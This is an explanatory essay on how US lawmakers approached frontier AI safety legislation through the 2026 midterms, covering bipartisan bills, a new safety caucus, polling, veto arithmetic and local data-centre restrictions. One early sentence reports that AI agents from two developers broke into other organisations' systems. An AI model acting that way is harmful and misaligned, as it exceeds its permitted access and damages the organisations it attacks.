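Until late 2026, Congress had done very little about frontier AI. A 2025 California law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but no federal equivalent existed. Then, in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes talks on a safety bill between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus that September, and Trump remained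 opposed to regulation.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so its likely next chair, had already proposed a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, started a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Voters also seem to want action. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans favoured safety guardrails for AI, a level of public demand that pandemic preparedness never had.

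Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. The morning after the election, Hashim expected the Democrats to have up to 261 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat agreed, a bill would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. That looks possible, since many Republicans were already working on bills. But Trump can veto whatever passes, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need 29 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A modest testing law that Trump is willing to sign therefore seems more likely before 2029 than a strong one passed against his wishes.

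The election may slow AI sooner by limiting data centres. On the same day, voters approved more than 30 local and state measures to restrict them. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. The measures are hardly a safety policy, because many of those voters were worried about their electricity bills and companies can build elsewhere.
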